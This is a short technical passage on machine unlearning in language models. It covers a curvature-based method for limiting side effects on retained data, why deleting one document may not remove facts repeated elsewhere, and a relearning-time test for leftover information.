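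To protect the rest of the model, *CurvDelta* (2026) uses K-FAC to restrict all changes during learning or unlearning to parameter directions in which the loss on the data to be preserved is nearly flat. The remaining curvature and the size of the change then limit any increase in that loss. This reduces the side effects of a deletion but doesn't limit how much information about the deleted examples remains.

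Deleting a document also doesn't necessarily remove the facts in it from the model. If a hundred other documents contain the same fact, a model trained without the first one would still learn it, so a deletion that left the fact in place would be perfect by Golatkar and colleagues' definition. To remove the fact, a company has to find the other documents too.

One could test deletion properly by training a smaller language model twice, once with a few hundred invented passages and once without, and then editing the first model to remove them. If the edit worked, both models should need the same number of fine-tuning steps to learn the passages. Golatkar and colleagues list this relearning time among the measurements an attacker could use. It can reveal leftover information that the model's ordinary answers do not.
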